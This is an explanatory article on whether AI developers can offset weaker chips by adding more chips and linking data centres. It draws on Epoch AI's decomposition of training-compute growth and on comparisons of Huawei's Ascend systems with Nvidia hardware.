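# Horizontal scaling across data centres as a substitute for better chips in AI training

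## What training compute is made of

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research institute Epoch AI. A single modern AI processor would need more than a thousand years to do that many operations, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands of processors. These processors are usually called chips, and the best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line.

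Part of the growth in training compute has come from better chips. If chips stopped improving, or if export controls kept a developer from buying the newest generation, the developer could in principle keep training compute growing by buying more of the same chips and, once its data centre was full, linking several sites. This is difficult in practice because the chips must exchange a lot of data during training.

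### The four factors

When a developer does not publish a figure for training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula, which amounts to:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs per second, and the peak is the most it can perform under ideal conditions. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from their own memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run turns into useful training arithmetic. For large runs it is typically 30 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes to its database of models.

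Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. That is about the speed of an Nvidia H100, whose peak works out at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ in the figures of Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Let them run at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about seventeen GPT-4s, and somewhat less than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4.

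Because the factors multiply, an increase in one can make up for a shortfall in another. A developer whose chips are half as fast can use twice as many. Developers already rely on this. In Epoch AI's data on leading models since 2018, the number of chips per training run grew faster than the speed of each chip.

Two of the factors are slipperier than they look, though. Peak FLOP/s depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. For training, Nvidia's current Rubin GPU has a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit ones, on NVIDIA's specification sheet. Whether it is four times or thirty-five times as fast as an H100 therefore depends partly on whether anyone bothered to compare like with like. (At 16 bits, it is four.)

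Utilisation is the more serious case, because it can fall as the number of chips rises. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on one GPU and then on two, four and seven, each in its own machine. Seven GPUs processed 4.69 times as much text per second as one, so each processed about 67 per cent as much as a GPU working alone. The links between the machines were far slower than a modern cluster's, and Avesani and colleagues warn against applying the percentage elsewhere, but the direction of the effect is general. If a developer bought ten times the chips and utilisation halved, it would pay ten times as much for five times the compute.

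### From the rack to the region

Horizontal scaling means raising total computing power by adding machines rather than improving each one. Network engineers divide it into three levels. "Scale-up" adds chips inside one tightly linked rack, though the name sounds like the opposite of horizontal scaling. "Scale-out" adds racks within a data centre. "Scale-across" links separate buildings or regions so that one job can use them all. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* puts the start of scale-across at about 500 metres. Operators link sites this way because a single site runs out of power, cooling or floor space.

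The links get slower at every level. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a cluster in which each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in its rack and 50 gigabytes per second to GPUs in other racks, one eighteenth as much. In Nvidia's newer Rubin racks, which hold 72 GPUs, the ratio is closer to seven to one. The gap exists because the GPUs in a rack sit within a few metres of each other and share a dedicated switching system, whereas traffic between racks passes through network cards and then layers of switches that serve thousands of machines.

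Higher up, the sharing of links becomes the main constraint. Engineers measure it as oversubscription, the ratio of what a shared link can carry to what the chips could send. At 1:8, if every chip sends at once, each gets an eighth of its full rate. Meta, which has trained models across several buildings, divides each building into zones of GPUs. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports oversubscription of 1:2 to 1:4 between zones, with a delay of 20 to 30 microseconds. Between buildings, the ratio starts at 1:3 and the delay at 50 microseconds. Between regions more than 200 kilometres apart, the ratio may be 1:8 or worse, with delays of up to several milliseconds.

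A developer with enough money can reduce the oversubscription by laying more fibre, but this does not shorten the delay. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass, so 100 kilometres adds half a millisecond each way, excluding any delay from switches.

### One training step

How much these delays hurt depends on how often the chips need to talk, and that follows from the way a model learns.

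A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps. Each step starts with a batch of text split into word fragments called tokens. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at every position in the batch. A formula turns the errors into a single score, the loss. The backward pass then works from the model's output back to its input to calculate the gradient, which contains one number per parameter indicating how the loss would change if that parameter changed. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

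Avesani and colleagues estimate that one training batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which is about 125,000 tokens long. Current runs typically use between one million and ten million tokens per step.

In ordinary training, the steps must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Extra chips can therefore speed up training only by sharing the work within a step, and they must combine their results at the end of it.

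### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide the work. Every chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and processes a share of the batch. In one of Avesani and colleagues' examples, a single GPU can handle 32,768 tokens at a time, so it needs sixteen rounds for a batch of 524,288. Eight GPUs need two rounds each, then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies remain identical. The chips communicate only once per update, but the gradient has one number per parameter, so for a model with a trillion parameters it takes up two terabytes at two bytes per number. The number of useful copies is also limited, because beyond the critical batch size, adding data to a step brings sharply diminishing returns.

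Data parallelism in this form stops working when the model no longer fits in one chip's memory. Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter model needs almost 8 terabytes for its parameters, gradients and optimiser records, and each GPU has less than 0.2 terabytes. One remedy is to "shard" the model. Each chip stores a slice of the model, collects the rest of a layer just before using it, and discards the collected part afterwards. This saves memory but increases traffic by about half.

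Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different groups of chips. Each group sends its intermediate results to the next, and in the backward pass the corresponding gradients travel the other way. Only adjacent groups communicate, but they do so for every portion of the batch, and a late transfer leaves the receiving group idle.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer. Each chip produces only part of a result, so the chips have to combine their results several times per layer. Avesani and colleagues give an example in which the chips do this every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. A round trip between buildings 100 kilometres apart takes a millisecond in the fibre alone.

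Expert parallelism applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which some layers consist of many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so at every such layer a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

The table gives the amounts that Avesani and colleagues calculate for eight chips and a very small model, which has 128 million parameters in the first three rows.

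| Kind of parallelism | What the chips exchange | How often | Amount each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for the whole model | Once per update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | Intermediate results, between neighbours | Twice per portion of the batch, at each boundary | 50 MB |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer, for each portion | 50 MB |
| Expert | Token data, to the experts and back | Four times per expert layer, for each portion | 44 MB per chip |

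Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism, and the natural arrangement is to put the kind that communicates most on the best links. Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism inside a zone, runs the pipeline between zones and uses data parallelism between buildings. Li and colleagues count two rounds of traffic between buildings per step with data parallelism on those links, compared with hundreds in a simulation of a production job that put the pipeline there instead. For models with many experts, however, the gradients are so large that Li and colleagues found the pipeline the better choice for the long links.

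### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Until 2023, developers mainly scaled up pretraining. Reinforcement learning became a second focus in 2024, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a proof or a piece of code. A set of chips called the trainer scores the attempts, computes a gradient and updates the model's parameters. It then sends the updated parameters to the chips that generate attempts.

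In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients, and the finished attempts are small. The largest transfer is the new version of the model, which is 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that sending it took 1.3 seconds over a fast data-centre link and 128 seconds over an ordinary long-distance one, while generating a round of attempts took about 45 seconds. Only 1 to 3 per cent of the parameters changed visibly in a step, because reinforcement learning makes very small adjustments and rounding to 16 bits wipes out many of them. By sending only the changes, the researchers cut the transfer for this model by a factor of 79.

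This works at large scale too. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used reinforcement learning to train a model with about a trillion parameters on GPUs in three regions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer uploaded a few gigabytes of changes to cloud storage after each step, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them without needing a direct connection to the trainer. Distance is therefore a much smaller obstacle for the generating half of reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though the trainer's own chips still have to combine gradients. Generating text also keeps chips less busy than training does, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning.

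### A company's compute and one run's compute

News about AI infrastructure is mostly about how many chips a company has, which can be a very poor guide to how much compute its largest training run used.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million. Put 1.7 million H100s into the formula, again at 40 per cent for 100 days, and the result is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or twelve times the figure for Grok 4. But roughly half of OpenAI's computing power that year went to serving users. Much of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that never come out. Of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10 per cent. For two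 smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they get 12 and 23 per cent. (These are shares of money. The shares of FLOP are probably higher, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.)

A company can therefore use new chips for a bigger training run or for more runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by late 2025, the largest single data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month.

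A developer cannot always combine extra sites on a single training run. Suppose it has three sites, each with the 100,000 chips of the earlier example. Even with no cable between them, the sites have three times the compute of one site and can complete three separate runs of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 100 days. To complete a single pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, all 300,000 chips must work on the same model, over the slowest links in the system, without losing much of their utilisation.

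## How much growth has come from more chips and how much from better ones

Training compute for the largest models has grown about 4.2× a year since 2018. Epoch AI estimated from its database of AI models that the number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the peak FLOP/s of each chip 1.41×. By these estimates, more chips account for about 41 per cent of the growth, longer runs for 33 per cent and faster chips for 27 per cent.

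### How the decomposition works

Epoch AI started from its list of notable models and dropped those published before 2018 and fine-tuned versions of existing models. Of the rest, it kept the 63 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each factor, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the value against publication date, and the slope gives an annual growth rate. They repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the slopes varied.

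A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so Epoch AI used the peak for whichever format the developer disclosed. If the developer disclosed none, Epoch AI generally assumed 16-bit numbers on chips that run faster with them and 32-bit numbers on the others.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
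| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | | |

The shares come from the logarithms. When factors multiply, there is no obvious way to say how much of the product belongs to each. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition:

ln(1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41) = 0.525 + 0.425 + 0.344 = 1.294

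Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the total, so the share for chip count is 0.525 / 1.294, or 41 per cent. Epoch AI does the division within each resample and gets a median of 40 per cent. At these rates, the number of chips doubles every 16 months, the length of a training run every 20 months and the speed of a chip every two years.

These estimates are not very precise. With the other two factors at their medians, chip count's share would be 35 per cent if chip count grew at the low end of its range and 46 per cent if it grew at the high end. The share also depends on which models count as frontier models. It is 48 per cent when only the five largest models at any time are counted instead of the ten largest.

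The table omits utilisation because Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation grew by about 1.1× a year, which would account for about 7 per cent of the growth, but the low end of the range is no increase.

A smooth trend also doesn't quite match how chip speed changes, since it jumps when developers adopt a new generation and then stays flat. Epoch AI also tried a stepped curve and found about the same average growth. The steps matter more over a year or two, because a developer between generations can increase training compute only by adding chips or training for longer.

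### Why the three rates fall short of the total

The product of the three growth rates is 3.65, well below the 4.17 in the last row. Compounded over six years, the difference is more than a factor of two.

The cause is missing data. A developer may disclose how many chips it used but not for how long, or the reverse, so each trend is fitted to a somewhat different set of models. If all three were fitted to the same set, the slopes of their straight-line fits would add up exactly to the slope for the product. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it knew all three factors, the product grew by 4.27× a year, and it found no statistically significant difference between that and the direct estimate. Rising utilisation can't explain why 4.27 is higher than 3.65, since neither number includes it.

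The shares therefore cover only about nine tenths of the growth (1.294 out of ln 4.17, or 1.428), and applying them to all of the growth means assuming that the rest splits in the same proportions. Chip count's share would be 46 per cent if it accounted for all of the rest and 37 per cent if it accounted for none of it.

The total also depends on which systems are counted. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put growth since 2018 at 4.2× a year after leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for playing the board game Go that used most of their compute to simulate games. With them included, the rate was 3.3×. Leaving them out seems right for a question about language models, but the estimate is very sensitive to those two data points.

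### Measuring the machines instead of the runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, counting all the linked chips on a single campus as one machine. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their 16-bit performance grew by 2.5× a year. Chip count and performance per chip each grew by 1.6× a year, so more chips and better chips contributed equally.

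Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth includes training time, which doesn't apply to a machine, so a fair comparison leaves it out. Chip count then accounts for 60 per cent of the remaining growth and chip speed for 40 per cent.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from who owned the machines. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit and more than 50 times the performance, so each chip was about seven times as fast. A trend that starts with large government machines and ends with company ones will show relatively slow growth in chip count, but almost all frontier training runs come from companies. When Pilz and colleagues looked only at company-owned machines, chip count grew by 1.82× a year and performance per chip by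 1.50×. On a logarithmic scale, chip count accounts for 60% of that growth and performance per chip for 40%, the same split as in Epoch AI's data.

Longer training runs account for most of the remaining difference between the growth of machines and the growth of training compute. The performance of company-owned machines grew by 3.0× a year if each is rated at its fastest number format. Training runs lengthened by about 1.4× a year over the same period, according to the estimate that Pilz and colleagues use. Together, these rates would increase training compute by about 4.2× a year.

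The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent, because the supercomputer dataset draws partly on Epoch AI's database of models. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset includes only 10 to 20 per cent of the machines that fit their definition. The largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, so the two studies can be compared on growth rates but not on the number of chips in a run.

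### What counts as a better chip

So far "better" has meant more peak FLOP/s per chip, but that figure can rise without any improvement in the chip's transistors, the microscopic switches that do the arithmetic.

One way to get more performance from each chip is to use shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. Developers mostly trained with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, switched to 16 bits late in that decade and have since been moving to 8. When Pilz and colleagues measured each machine's performance in its fastest number format instead of at 16 bits, growth in chip count fell to 1.46× a year and growth in performance per chip rose to 1.77×. Better chips then accounted for 60% of the growth instead of half, on almost the same set of machines.

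The gain from shorter numbers is real as long as the model learns as well with them, but it can't continue for long, because three halvings reduce an 8-bit number to a single bit. Epoch AI's 1.41× may miss part of this gain, because Epoch assumes 16 bits when a developer doesn't disclose the length. If laboratories have switched to 8 bits without disclosing it, chip speed has grown faster than the table shows.

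Another way is to put more silicon into each chip. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, the successor to the H100's generation, consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package. The added silicon shows up as a faster chip if an analyst counts packages, and as more chips if the analyst counts pieces. Total compute is the same either way, but the split between more chips and better ones depends partly on packaging. Announced chip counts can be ambiguous by a similar factor. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the 500,000 "chips" planned for a French data centre are single GPUs or modules that hold two each.

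Faster chips also use more power. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a rated power of 400 watts and about 32 per cent of the H100's peak FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. The H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. The H100 therefore delivers 3.2 times the A100's FLOP/s per chip, but only 1.8 times its FLOP/s per watt. Measured in logarithms, nearly half of the improvement per chip came from using more power.

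The same thing happened across the leading supercomputers. According to Pilz and colleagues, their power needs grew by 1.95× a year while their chip count grew by 1.60×, so power per chip rose by about 1.2× a year. Performance per watt improved by 1.34×. The growth in performance per chip thus breaks down roughly as

1.6 ≈ 1.34 (performance per watt) × 1.2 (watts per chip)

and efficiency contributed a little over 60 per cent of it. Most of the power figures are themselves estimates from the chips' rated power, so this is mainly a statement about specification sheets. If the same proportion held in Epoch AI's decomposition, more efficient chips would account for only about a sixth of the growth in training compute since 2018, and some of that would still be due to shorter numbers.

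Whether a larger chip that uses more power counts as "better" depends on what limits the developer. It makes training easier to coordinate, because more of the traffic stays inside the package. But it helps little when electricity is the limit, because a site with a fixed power supply can hold fewer of the larger chips and gains only to the extent that they do more arithmetic per watt.

### Has the split changed?

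Epoch AI's decomposition still seems to be the only one that covers all three factors. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, lists the same three sources of growth but gives no separate rate for each. Its overall rate for language models is faster, at 5× a year since 2020.

Epoch AI has a newer estimate of growth in training time, which it put at about 1.4× a year since 2020 among 38 language models that ranked in the top five by compute. Dividing 5 by 1.4 leaves 3.6× a year for the hardware. If chip speed kept growing at the old rate of 1.41×, the number of chips must have grown by about 2.5× a year, or a bit less if utilisation rose. Chip count would then account for well over half of the growth. This calculation mixes different samples and periods, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that for language models the 41 per cent is more likely too low than too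 high.

Data on the largest data centres also suggest that growth in compute has come mostly from using more power. Since August 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3× a year), according to Epoch AI. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3× a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute per watt therefore improved by about 1.4× a year, and roughly 70 per cent of the growth came from using more power. These figures do not distinguish between adding chips and using chips that each draw more power, but either way that growth came from building larger sites.

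Google's TPUs provide a recent example in which it is possible to separate them. Broadcom, which helps design the chips and supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, some 65 per cent more than in the second, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power doubled to that of 2 million H100s. The rest is arithmetic:

- Second quarter: about 485,000 chips with the power of 1 million H100s, or 2.1 H100s per chip.
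- Third quarter: about 800,000 chips with the power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip.

Compute per chip therefore rose about 1.2×. On a log scale, chip count accounts for 72 per cent of the growth (ln 1.65 / ln 2) and better chips for the other 28 per cent.

The improvement per chip came from a change in the mix of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's seventh-generation TPU at about 2.3 H100s, so an average of 2.5 implies that some of the chips were more powerful. That fits a statement by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, reported in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, that the company had begun production shipments of the eighth-generation TPU 8i. These comparisons use peak 8-bit operations, so they leave out the new generation's support for 4-bit numbers, which doubles the throughput of its main arithmetic units, according to NAND Research.

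In this example, the number of chips is more reliable than the compute per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Broadcom doesn't publish the number of TPUs it ships, so Epoch AI infers it from the company's comments on its earnings, press reports and a model of production costs and profit margins. In January 2026 the researchers revised their assumptions about which generations Google was buying. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that this raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36 per cent, but their estimated number by only 5 per cent. The implied compute per chip therefore rose by 29 per cent, which is more than the whole improvement between the two quarters. One quarter is also a short period, and the shipments include chips that will be used only to run models for users, not to train them.

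### If chips stopped improving

If another factor stalls, the number of chips has to grow faster to keep training compute growing at 4.17× a year. For example, if chips stop getting faster but runs keep getting longer, the number of chips must grow by 4.17 / 1.53, or 2.7× a year. The table also shows how many chips a developer that starts with 100,000 would have at each growth rate.

| What stops growing | Required growth in chip count | Chips after three years |
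|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9× a year | 720,000 |
| FLOP/s per chip | 2.7× a year | 2.0 million |
| Run length | 3.0× a year | 2.6 million |
| Both | 4.2× a year | 7.3 million |

The top row gives 1.9×, but Epoch AI measured 1.69×. The difference again comes from missing data, because the three measured rates do not quite multiply to 4.17×. The fair baseline for the other rows is therefore 1.9×.

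A developer would need more extra chips if training runs stopped getting longer than if chips stopped improving, because run length has been growing faster. Run length is also more likely to stall soon, since runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile economically. If it does, a developer with full access to the newest chips may still have to increase its chip count by 3.0× a year to stay on trend. If both factors stall, the 5× trend for language models would require 125 times as many chips after three years. For comparison, the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing by about 2.5× a year.

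All these rates assume constant utilisation. If utilisation fell by a tenth every year as runs spread over more chips and sites, the 4.2× in the bottom row would become 4.6×.

They also assume that when chips stop improving, their size and number format stop changing too. Suppose instead that efficiency stalls but manufacturers keep building larger packages, so that each chip gains 1.2× a year by drawing more power. The number of chips would then have to grow by only 2.3× a year, but their electricity use would still grow by 2.7×, as it would if the developer bought more of the old chips.

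## How many weaker chips replace a better one

The replacement ratio is the number of weaker chips needed to do the work of one stronger chip on a given job. The calculations so far have treated it as the ratio of peak speeds, so that two chips replace one that is twice as fast. In practice it is usually higher. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 76 per cent of the H100's peak FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (752 trillion against 989 trillion). But Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the chip reached only about 60 per cent of the H100's performance when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tested it. The ratio in those tests was therefore about 1.7, compared with 1.3 based on peak speeds.

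China is the best place to see how far using more chips can make up for using weaker ones. US export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies since October 2022, and Huawei has responded by linking together far more of its own.

### Why the ratio exceeds the gap in peak speed

For training, the replacement ratio is the product of three other ratios, each of which divides the stronger chip's figure by the weaker chip's:

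replacement ratio = ratio of peak FLOP/s × ratio of utilisation × ratio of goodput

Goodput is the share of a job's running time that produces lasting progress, after failures and restarts.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates how many Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's newest chip, it takes to replace one GB300, a top version of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. The estimates are based on specifications and published results, not on running both chips on the same job.

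| What the chips have to supply | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Peak FLOP/s, or answers to users | 3 to 5 |
| Training of a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

The formula gives a similar figure for training. With 8-bit numbers, the GB300 has about five times the peak speed. Huawei has reported 30 per cent utilisation for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends, and Cunningham assumes that a large Chinese cluster has a goodput of 40 to 75 per cent. Take 65 per cent, and suppose that the Nvidia cluster has 40 per cent utilisation and 90 per cent goodput:

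5 × (0.40 / 0.30) × (0.90 / 0.65) ≈ 9.2

Replacing one better chip would take 8 weaker chips at one end of the goodput range and 15 at the other. Chinese developers don't publish the quantity that accounts for nearly all of this difference.

The ratio is much lower for answering users because a chip running a finished model spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the arithmetic units, therefore matters more than peak FLOP/s, and Huawei is only about a factor of two behind in bandwidth. Training involves more arithmetic per byte, so the full gap in arithmetic speed affects it. Memory capacity also matters for training, because a copy of the model has to be split across more chips when each has less memory. When Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a large model on Chinese chips with less than 80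 gigabytes of memory each, memory was the main bottleneck.

Tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest links, which connect 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack. If five weaker chips replace each GPU, the same work needs 360 chips connected this way. If the group is smaller, some of the traffic has to use the much slower links between racks.

Weaker chips also tend to use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 watts. Three 910Cs match its 16-bit speed, but at 700 watts each they draw 2,100 watts. The difference again depends on the job. Cunningham estimates that the newer 950DT uses about as much energy as a GB300 for each token it generates for users.

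The effect of software is harder to quantify, but it can be very large. In a 2026 study of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the software on the same kind of Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per GPU. Nvidia has refined its programming platform, CUDA, for more than fifteen years. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

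Coordination losses grow with the number of chips, so the replacement ratio grows faster than the gap in speed. Suppose utilisation falls by 7 per cent each time a developer doubles its chip count, so that twice the chips give 1.86 times the compute. The developer then needs 3.4 times as many chips to replace ones that are 3 times as fast, and 24 times as many to replace ones that are 17.5 times as fast. The 7 per cent is an illustration, but any steady loss has this effect.

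### Substitutes or complements

Someone who thinks that numbers can fully replace quality could argue as follows:

1. Training compute is the product of chip count, peak speed, utilisation and training time.
2. A model learns equally well from an operation whichever chip performs it.
3. Utilisation stays the same as the developer adds chips.
4. The developer can buy, house and power as many weaker chips as it needs.
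5. So more chips can make up for any shortfall in quality, at the ratio of the peak speeds.

On this view, count and quality are substitutes. The opposing argument treats them as complements, which is the economists' term for things that are more useful together:

1. Every chip is a separate machine that needs memory, a network connection and space in a rack, and that can fail.
2. Some of these burdens lower utilisation or goodput, and the others use up money, electricity and scarce parts.
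3. Better chips supply the same FLOP/s with fewer machines, so they reduce all of these burdens together.
4. So a developer gets more out of each additional chip if its chips are good, by more than the difference in peak speed.

Most of the disagreement is over the third and fourth premises of the first argument. The first premise is true by definition. The second is nearly true, but the 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a developer that trains in 8-bit on Nvidia's chips would have to convert the job or use 16 bits.

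The two disputed premises are that utilisation doesn't fall as the cluster grows and that the supply of chips doesn't run out. If utilisation falls, the developer needs more of the weaker chips to replace each better one, but it can still make the substitution as long as it can get enough of them.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

A manufacturer with enough weaker chips can use them in place of a smaller number of better ones, as Huawei does in its CloudMatrix 384. The system links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one fast group in 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for the switches. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs.

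| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to Nvidia's rack |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3× |
| Speed of each chip | About one third |
| Total 16-bit FLOP/s | Almost 2× |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1× |
| Power | 4.1× |
| Power per FLOP/s | 2.5× |

The total is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. "Almost 2×" is slightly high, since the two power figures imply a ratio of 4.1 / 2.5, or about 1.6×. At that ratio, a developer could match Nvidia's rack with about 234 of the 384 chips, or 3.3 for each Blackwell, but would need 2.5 times the electricity.

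Most of the power penalty comes from the chips. According to their specification sheets, the B200 performs 2.1 times as many operations per watt as the 910C, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for the rest of the system. Optics probably account for much of that. Nvidia connects the GPUs in its rack with copper cables, but copper works only over short distances, so a group spanning 16 racks needs optical links. CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a 256-GPU system of this kind in 2022 and then dropped it because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

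Patel and colleagues think the trade makes sense for China, which they believe is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. However, all of these figures describe peak capacity and do not show what utilisation CloudMatrix would reach in a long training run.

### Horinger and Abilene

Whole data centres can be compared in the same way. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the Ascend 910B and 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A natural comparison is the site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses Oracle's Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives that site's figures, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks it third among the sites Epoch tracks worldwide, after Amazon's New Carlisle and xAI's Colossus 2.

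| November 2026 | Horinger | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,019,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 824 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $31.2 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,237 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $30,600 |

Abilene gets 2.6 times as much computing power from each megawatt, close to the 2.5 that Patel and colleagues found for a single system.

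Both power figures are for IT power, which covers servers and network equipment but not cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that these overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent. Abilene's figure is better supported because it matches what the companies involved have said about each building, whereas Horinger's relies more on satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

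Empty racks could also distort the comparison. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger's buildings hold 76 per cent of the chips they have room for, in line with a reported occupancy rate for the area. If the 170 megawatts is the power the buildings could draw when full, a full Horinger would supply about 626 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Abilene's advantage would shrink to a factor of 2.0.

The definition of an H100-equivalent can overstate the 910C's performance in training. Epoch AI counts peak 8-bit operations, and it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C doesn't support these natively, so its rating must be based on integer or 16-bit performance. In a run where Nvidia's chips used 8 bits and the 910Cs used 16, each 910C would do half the work its rating suggests, and the gap per megawatt would be about fivefold.

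Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at every site, whatever the chips, so its cost figures add no information beyond the power figures. Chip prices are better evidence, though the data are patchy. In 2022 the 910B had about a third of the H100's speed and cost about a third as much ($16,000 against $44,000), so the two offered about the same speed per dollar. For the latest chips, Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and it estimates that the B300 offers 3.4 times as many 4-bit FLOP/s per dollar.

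Newer Ascend chips may not narrow the gap in power efficiency. Epoch AI expects Horinger to open a building with 950DT chips in early 2028, which would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. That is only 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, although these chips do support 8-bit floating-point numbers.

### Why memory limits Huawei first

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, so Nvidia's average chip is 6.6 times as powerful as Huawei's. To match Nvidia's total computing power, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips, or 6.6 for each of Nvidia's, instead of the estimated one for every four.

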